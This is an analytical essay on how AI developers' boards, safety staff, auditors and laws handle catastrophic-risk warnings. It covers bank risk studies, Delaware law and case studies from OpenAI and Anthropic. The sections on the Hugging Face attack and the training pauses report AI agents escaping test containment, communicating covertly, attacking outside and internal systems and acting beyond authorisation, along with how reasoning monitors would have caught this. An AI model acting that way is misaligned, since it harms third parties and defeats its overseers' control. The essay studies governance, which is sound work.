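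Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for letting staff speak up. Anthropic promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and a route to a director if the complaint was about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its 2026 policy adds quarterly updates to the board on all reports of possible violations, and prompt notice when a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk. These measures respond well to the fear of becoming known as a troublemaker, which Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews. They do less for employees whose concerns don't involve a violation. For example, a tester who thinks the company followed every rule but got the probability of harm wrong by a factor of ten has nothing to report through this channel.

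The scores measure what companies have written down, and some companies may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the results its framework had promised. A company could also score well with a badly designed process, because the criteria require only that a process exist.

The scorers work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that came third. They took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also did the scoring. Someone who thinks aviation and nuclear power are poor models for AI would reject many of the criteria, but probably not the idea that a policy should name who can stop a release. Anthropic's scores are for an earlier policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

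### The case for internal auditors

None of these rules lets a board find out for itself whether warnings are getting through. Internal auditors could check this, because they answer to the directors and not to the executives whose work they review. An auditor could pick 20 serious concerns from the testers' own notes and follow each one upward to see whether it reached the board, and in what words. The directors would then know how much a lack of warnings should reassure them. In the earlier example, where four managers each passed on 80% of serious concerns, the auditor would expect only about 8 of the 20 to have reached the board.

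Schuett argues that internal auditors would help an AI developer find risk practices that don't work, give its board a more accurate picture of the danger and give whistleblowers somewhere to go. He cites studies of other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and, for audits of computer systems, better information security. These links are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors.

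Schuett also lists three drawbacks: audits slow the company down, senior management can capture the auditors, and an audit's success depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious in a field this new. An auditor who can't understand a model evaluation would have to take the testers' word for it, much as the audit heads in the OnRisk interviews seem to have done with their technology staff on cybersecurity.

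*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things an auditor could examine. Audits of the model itself, which might check whether the tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should, give the most direct evidence. But they need scarce experts, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, are cheaper because ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills. Audits of governance, which cover release decisions, escalation and who can override whom, cost the least, cause the least disruption and stay valid the longest.

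The cheap kind of audit is the most useful for checking whether directors hear about danger. But it could find that every report arrived on time and was signed by the right people, even if the test behind the report was worthless. Gomez and colleagues therefore see advantages in combining the levels of audit, although this costs more in total.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its release process once a year would release about three models between audits. More frequent audits would take more of the safety team's time. Auditors also need access to sensitive material, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Outside firms are more independent but add to that risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access.

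Going public won't necessarily give Anthropic internal auditors who review its safety tests. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list, has not required companies to have an internal audit function, though the New York Stock Exchange does. Even where a listed company has internal auditors, they may check only its accounts.

### What the law requires

Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's main company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors have. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Carelessness alone does not breach this duty, because a plaintiff has to show bad faith, and these claims rarely succeed.

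Two cases have got past that hurdle. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021, a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

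By this reasoning, the board of an AI developer would be unwise to go without regular reports on catastrophic risk. But the duty is a weak check on the board's judgement. It concerns whether directors receive warnings and respond in good faith, so a board that reads every report and still underestimates the danger has complied. Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk when no law was broken, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. The shareholders who bring these suits seek compensation for the company's losses, so harm to outsiders matters only as far as it cost the company money.

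A 2023 ruling about McDonald's may help warnings reach the board. The court held that executives, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags upward. An executive who withholds a safety team's warning in bad faith therefore takes a personal legal risk.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates AI developers directly. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also give certain employees an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which is close to the definition of an AI safety specialist used here. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter,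 it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

This is the clearest legal route from a safety team to a boardroom, and it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the managers in between. But a concern that arrives the day after a quarterly briefing could wait three months for the next one, long enough for a model to be released. No one can use the channel to stop a release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a fiftieth of the $50 million that the release in the earlier example would earn. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework.

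SB 53 has also changed which harms a company has to consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm much more narrowly, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the newer framework's threshold for deaths but not the older one's. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the newer one in May. A director at OpenAI should therefore establish which definition is being used before asking whether a model poses a "catastrophic" or "severe" risk.

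Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The amendments removed the only provision in the legislature's original bill that might have stopped a release, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

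The European Union's rules go furthest in specifying how a company organises itself. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to say who oversees severe risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. These roles closely match the three lines model, with the board at the top.

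Gomez and colleagues read the commitment as requiring that the results of the assurance work reach the board or an equivalent body, while letting the company choose who does the work. The choice of board also matters. For European purposes, OpenAI gives oversight to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and presents important changes to its legal framework to them and to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. But the parent company's chief executive, whom the Irish directors don't appoint, makes the final decision on a release.

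### Whether powerful risk officers prevent losses

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that a company will take fewer bad risks if its specialists have more standing. Banks provide the best test of that assumption, because their chief risk officers varied widely in rank before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks' losses are on record.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. The index includes whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was one of the five best-paid people at the bank, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers whether the independent directors on the board's risk committee had banking experience and how often the committee met.

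Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and higher share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days of the year. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) similarly found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive.

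One objection is that cautious banks tend to choose powerful risk officers and would fail less often anyway. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, each with a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, and 50 reckless ones, each with a 30% chance. Powerful risk officers work at 40 of the cautious banks and only 10 of the reckless ones, but have no effect on failures. On average, 7 of the 50 banks with powerful officers would fail, compared with 13 of the 50 without, so the officers would appear to cut failures nearly in half.

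*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 Russian debt crisis also tended to do badly in the financial crisis a decade later, which suggests that a bank's appetite for risk can persist even as its staff changes.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by following the same banks from 1995 to 2010. A bank with stronger risk management in one year had lower tail risk in the next, even after they allowed for permanent differences between banks. A lasting culture of caution can't explain that result, but a change in culture could, since a new chief executive who wanted a safer bank might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year. Selection could also hide a real benefit of risk management, because a bank that plans to take more risk has good reason to hire a stronger risk officer first.

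Appointing a risk officer can also lead a bank to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin examined 157 large American banks over the same years and found that those with a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives that later did so much damage. They suggest that traders and managers felt freer to take risks once watching for them was someone else's job. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned how much power the risk function has rather than whether a bank has a risk officer at all. A company that gives its risk officer a senior title but little authority may end up worse off than one that appoints nobody.

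The bank findings are harder to apply to AI developers. A bank's risk officer guards against losses that would fall mostly on the bank itself, so the officer and the shareholders want much the same thing. An officer who delays a model's release because it might help somebody start an epidemic is protecting strangers at the shareholders' expense, and may need more protection from dismissal than any bank's officer had. Rank alone could also be misleading. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder, and so would probably score very well on the bank index's measures of pay and seniority, but would also have more to gain from a successful launch than almost anyone else in the company.

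## Release decisions at AI developers

To see how directors and specialists behave when they disagree about a particular model, we need to look at actual decisions rather than written rules. Most of the decisions on the public record come from OpenAI. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers questioned former directors, executives and safety staff under oath, including about how OpenAI had released its models.

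Much of that testimony covers 2022 and 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its directors had to put the organisation's mission ahead of its investors.

### ChatGPT and two disputed safety reviews

Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't a neutral witness. She objected that management hadn't communicated with the board, not that ChatGPT was dangerous. If she is right, the directors had no chance to assess the risk before the release.

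Two other disputes concern OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. The disputes involve different models, about a year apart, and different alleged faults. Press accounts sometimes merge them because both involve a version of GPT-4 and a question about a safety review.

In the earlier case, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk.

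Here the directors seem to have been more alarmed than Campbell, a safety specialist. Campbell was assessing the model, but a director who hears about a missed review also has to consider whether the company will follow its own procedure when a model really is dangerous.

The later dispute is about what Altman told his colleagues. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment". According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, the New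 Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But AI Directory, a website that summarised Murati's testimony, reports that she sent the model through the review anyway. If so, Molo was wrong about the missing review, though Altman could still have made the false statement. The review would then have happened only because Murati checked the claim with OpenAI's lawyer herself.

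Altman's replies at the trial were mostly general. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he said "I believe so" when asked whether he was completely trustworthy. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither article includes an answer from him about India or GPT-4 Turbo.

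An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims failed because Musk had brought them too late, so the court did not decide whether what the witnesses said about safety reviews was true.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. He didn't know whether Molo's account of GPT-4 Turbo was true, but said that if it was, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

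Suppose a director is 80% sure that a chief executive is reliable. Suppose also that a reliable chief executive would fail to mention a skipped review 5% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. If the director then discovers a skipped review that the chief executive never mentioned, the director's confidence should fall to about 29%. The model may have been harmless, but the director now has much less reason to trust the chief executive's report on the next model.

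### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Bloomberg, former directors testified at the trial that they dismissed him over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. One of them, Tasha McCauley, said in her deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

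Much of the directors' information came from other senior people at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls discussing the subject with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. Either D'Angelo or all three then asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

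These directors therefore had a source of information that didn't pass through the chief executive, which many boards lack. They had to ask for the information, though, and the two people who provided it had grievances. Murati said Altman had undermined her in her job.

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, over 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of the safety staff must have signed, unless there were very few of them. This is the reverse of what we would expect if directors always took danger more lightly than the people below them, since the staff would then have been pressing the board to act.

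Their signatures don't show that they thought OpenAI's models were safe, because an employee could share the directors' worries and still think dismissing Altman would destroy the company. Murati had given the board evidence against him, yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The employees also had jobs and shares to protect, and most had seen much less of the evidence than the directors had.

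The case is a weaker counterexample than it appears, because the former directors' stated reasons were about honesty and oversight. They did not testify to estimating a higher chance of catastrophe than Altman did. A board that dismisses a chief executive for hiding a problem is objecting to the concealment, whether the problem is a safety risk or a bad investment.

OpenAI's board also differed greatly from most boards, which answer to shareholders. McCauley joined it in 2018 believing its structure would help it resist pressure from investors. At an ordinary company, shareholders might have objected to losing a successful chief executive long before the staff did.

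The outcome may also have changed the kind of person who sits on the board. After Altman returned, two independent directors resigned and others replaced them. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". If worried directors confront a chief executive, lose and leave, a later survey of the board will find less worried directors, even though nobody has changed their mind.

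### How OpenAI missed the warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The frameworks discussed earlier mostly govern whether a company may release a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and did serious harm by attacking Hugging Face. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release to the public, so the directors' power to halt a release was of little use.

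The key decision was whether to stop a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several chances to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent (a model working on its own) use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Did not recognise the wider significance |
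| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage | Security staff closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of login credentials | Staff began stopping the tests |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between the last two dates. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

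OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. In the earlier examples, warnings were lost as managers passed news upward. Here, the information also failed to get from the team that had seen the message board to the people handling the outage.

There is also no public sign that directors overruled worried specialists. On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June while responding to a security alert, which is the sort of work internal risk specialists do. They may have grown used to odd behaviour. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

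OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Still, the staff may have been less careless than they look in hindsight. We don't know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and stopping every test after every alert would have made research impossible. OpenAI normally ran automated monitors that read the reasoning of many of its models and flagged suspicious behaviour, but it didn't run them during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

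For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose a pause costs $1 million, an attack would cost $100 million, and there is a 5% chance that the alert is real. Continuing then has an expected cost of $5 million, so a pause is worthwhile even though the alert is probably false. The rule also protects the employee on call, who no longer has to justify interrupting an expensive test over a 5% chance of an attack.

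It is unclear what the directors knew before the attack. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. The committee's first known involvement came after the attack, when it oversaw the company's review of the incident, according to an OpenAI spokesperson (Fortune, 2026).

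### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the attack. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but both accounts describe senior staff with separate responsibilities for subjects such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

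Directors need to know who now assesses a model's overall risk. Specialists in cyber and biological risk may each judge a model acceptable without considering how the two dangers add up. Constantin argues that no single team now has that overall view. Jain might provide it if she has the time and staff. The reorganisation was reportedly part of streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public, but it is unclear from either side's account whether the directors approved it.

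The reorganisation doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders took catastrophic risk less seriously. A company might move risk specialists into other teams to give them more influence over daily work, or to make them easier to ignore. We would need evidence about later decisions to tell which.

### The training pauses and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for its tests and more monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training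 run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

On 25 September, soon after restarting training, OpenAI announced another pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that hours earlier the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching American government websites. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report links the pause to another event, on 20 September, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

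Three days later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but was too ready to do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The company later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

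This is the clearest of OpenAI's cases in which specialists raised a concern and the company held back a model, but it doesn't establish that the two disagreed. The public announcement would have looked much the same whether executives were just as worried as the researchers or needed weeks of persuasion. Condon and NPR don't mention the board having a role in either September decision.

OpenAI faced other pressures to pause. Lawmakers were demanding action, and the delay came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A chief executive who thought the danger was small might still pause training to keep researchers. Freedman nevertheless considered OpenAI's effort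 legitimate, and Toner, the former director, called the August pause a positive sign.

It also matters who can end a pause. If the executives who announced it can end it on their own judgement, it protects the public only while they remain worried. In October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

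In November, OpenAI began placing assessors from METR and three other outside organisations inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors evaluate how well OpenAI's models follow their intended goals and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. How much this helps the board depends on whether the assessors' findings go straight to the directors or through executives first.

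### When the board's committee asked for a delay

The best evidence of directors restraining a release is the trial testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for information or data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that management had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

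In those two cases, the directors were apparently more cautious than the people who wanted to proceed. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't identify the models, the dates or the reasons. Nobody has published the number of releases that the committee reviewed, so we can't tell how often it disagrees with management. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's judgement, or because the delays were too short to be worth contesting.

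Directors' requests for more data may matter more than formal delays. Part-time directors can't test a model themselves, but they can refuse to decide until someone shows them test results. Waiting slows the company down, which gives managers a reason to bring better evidence to the next review.

The committee has limited means to do more. It had four members when Fortune (2025) profiled Kolter, none full-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, although the nonprofit Foundation has hired people to give away money. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, but had not yet done so. The group also notes that two newly appointed directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

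These criticisms come from a group that opposed the restructuring, and the company may have better arrangements than the ones it has disclosed. Still, a committee without its own staff would depend heavily on the company for the evidence it needs to challenge the company.

### How Anthropic held back its first Claude

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT was released. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

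Anthropic's leaders were the cautious party in this case, and there is no public sign that their safety staff or directors disagreed with them. Many of the company's founders had worked on AI safety, so its leaders and specialists overlapped more than usual. Their caution also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had the first successful chatbot.

Anthropic eventually released Claude after months of studying it, partly because the competition had changed. Suppose a company thinks that releasing a chatbot carries a 1% chance of starting a dangerous race. Once a rival has released one, the race has begun, and the same release may add only 0.1%. A director who sees only the second figure might think the company has reduced the danger, even though the model is no safer and most of the difference comes from the rival's release.

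In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws, to selected organisations rather than withholding it altogether. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to chosen partners first. A restricted release gives a company some evidence from real use before the public has access, but it depends on choosing trustworthy partners.

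That August, OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about pausing. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need one for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

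But this does not show that OpenAI's leaders now rated the danger higher. OpenAI's models had deliberately broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had received internet access by accident. If OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, it had more reason to stop even if both companies agreed about how dangerous the models were. This is the difference between inherent and residual risk that came up in the auditors' interviews.

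### The cases side by side

The table separates concern about a model from concern about honesty or procedure where the record allows.

| Case | Who was more worried | Who decided | Directors' known part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | No public dispute | Anthropic's leaders | Unknown | Release in March 2023 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Directors, about not hearing of it | OpenAI's management | Complained about the lack of communication | ChatGPT stayed available |
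| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Directors, apparently about the missed review | Microsoft | Treated it as a red flag | Contributed to Altman's removal |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati, about Altman's statement | Murati, by one account | No known part in the review | The model went to review, by the same account |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Directors, about honesty and oversight | The board | Dismissed him | He returned within five days, and two directors left |
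| Two delayed OpenAI models, dates unknown | The board's safety committee | The committee | Formally requested delays | The releases moved back |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Unclear | On-call staff, who let a test continue | Oversaw the later review | An attack, then a training pause |
| Training pause, September 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI's management | Unknown | Training stopped until OpenAI had more safeguards |
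| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers, about unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI's management | Unknown | A delay, and later a successor |

In none of these cases did directors push for a release that their specialists tried to stop. That is weaker evidence against the suspicion about directors than it seems, because the table includes only decisions that somebody made public. Journalists would find little evidence of a board quietly accepting a release its safety staff disliked, and even less of a board quietly blocking one, because there would be no product. Kolter described his committee's two formal delays only because he had to testify in a lawsuit about something else.

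Agreements rarely reach the press. Suppose directors and specialists at AI developers agree on 90 of 100 release decisions, and the press reports 1 of those agreements and 4 of the 10 disagreements. A reader would see conflict in 80% of the reported cases, although it occurred in only 10% of the decisions. The reported cases can show that directors are sometimes more worried than specialists, but not how often.

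## Escalating warnings and incidents at AI developers

Employees who think a danger needs a decision from someone more senior usually start with their managers. If that fails, they can go to the board or someone outside the company or, as a last resort, resign publicly. We can trace warnings through some of these steps in several recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

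In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for alerting the police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

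Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Police say that on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the shooting.

Accounts differ on who decided in June not to alert police. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) describes leaders overruling staff who had warned them. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the dozen employees debated whether to make a report and decided against it themselves. Both articles rely on the Journal's reporting, so the difference may only be loose wording.

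Sam Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April but did not mention that employees had recommended a report. In a separate letter to Canadian ministers, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company would now consider telling the police even if a user had not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that it would have referred Van Rootselaar's conversations under the new rules. The company also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. As The Next Web points out, these changes are voluntary, and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

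In September, people who had been at the school filed 30 lawsuits making a more serious allegation. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. One plaintiff alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

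Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators had recommended a report.

No public account mentions OpenAI consulting an outside director. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so if the plaintiffs are right, one director took part, but as an executive. The company's safety frameworks cover harm on a much larger scale and would not have required anyone to report a possible attack by one gunman to the board, so directors would have heard about it only if somebody had chosen to tell them.

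### Probability, threshold or privacy

OpenAI's staff and managers could have disagreed about how likely an attack was, how likely it had to be before the company called the police, or how much weight a user's privacy deserved. The Next Web reports that the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". OpenAI's threshold for calling the police also required an imminent risk, so the managers presumably either thought the risk was lower or read "imminent" more strictly.

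The rule change suggests that the reporting threshold mattered most, since OpenAI says it would now report the same conversations. Under the old rule, an investigator could be fairly sure that a user would attack somebody and still have no grounds for a report because the user had not mentioned a date. But OpenAI gave this explanation after eight people had died, and a company may find it easier to admit that its rule was too strict than that its managers misjudged the danger the user posed.

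Privacy is one reason for a high threshold. OpenAI has reason not to report everyone it flags, because a needless report might send armed police to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story. Kwon says his teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. The Next Web presumes that executives also weighed the risk to OpenAI's reputation, which Kwon denies.

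The shooting makes the conversations look like a more obvious warning than they may have been in June 2025, when they were among an unknown number that mentioned violence. There is no public figure for how many other users OpenAI's staff wanted to report, or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Nobody has published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge them. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, chose not to ask what they contained, to avoid compromising the police investigation. A report to the police might not have prevented the attack either. But the employees who wanted to call the police said so eight months before the attack, so hindsight did not influence their judgement.

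### Where to set the bar for a police report

Lowering the bar for reporting users catches more attackers, but because attacks are rare, it also means reporting many more harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot company flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and 10 of them will go on to attack someone. With a high bar, which requires a target, a weapon and a date, the company reports 3 of the attackers and 30 of the 9,990 harmless users. With a lower bar, it reports 7 attackers and 700 harmless users.

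| | High bar | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Harmless users reported, out of 9,990 | 30 | 700 |
| Chance that a reported user is an attacker | 9% | 1% |

The lower bar leads to reports on 4 more attackers and 670 more harmless people, about 168 for each extra attacker. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the lower bar prevents 3.5 attacks a year instead of 1.5, with 335 needless reports for each extra attack prevented. Many people would accept this if a typical attack were like the one in Tumbler Ridge, but not if it were a fist fight.

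Police who receive 707 reports instead of 33 also have less time for each one. If they could stop only a fifth of the attackers reported under the lower bar, they would prevent 1.4 attacks a year, slightly fewer than under the high bar, even though more attackers would be identified.

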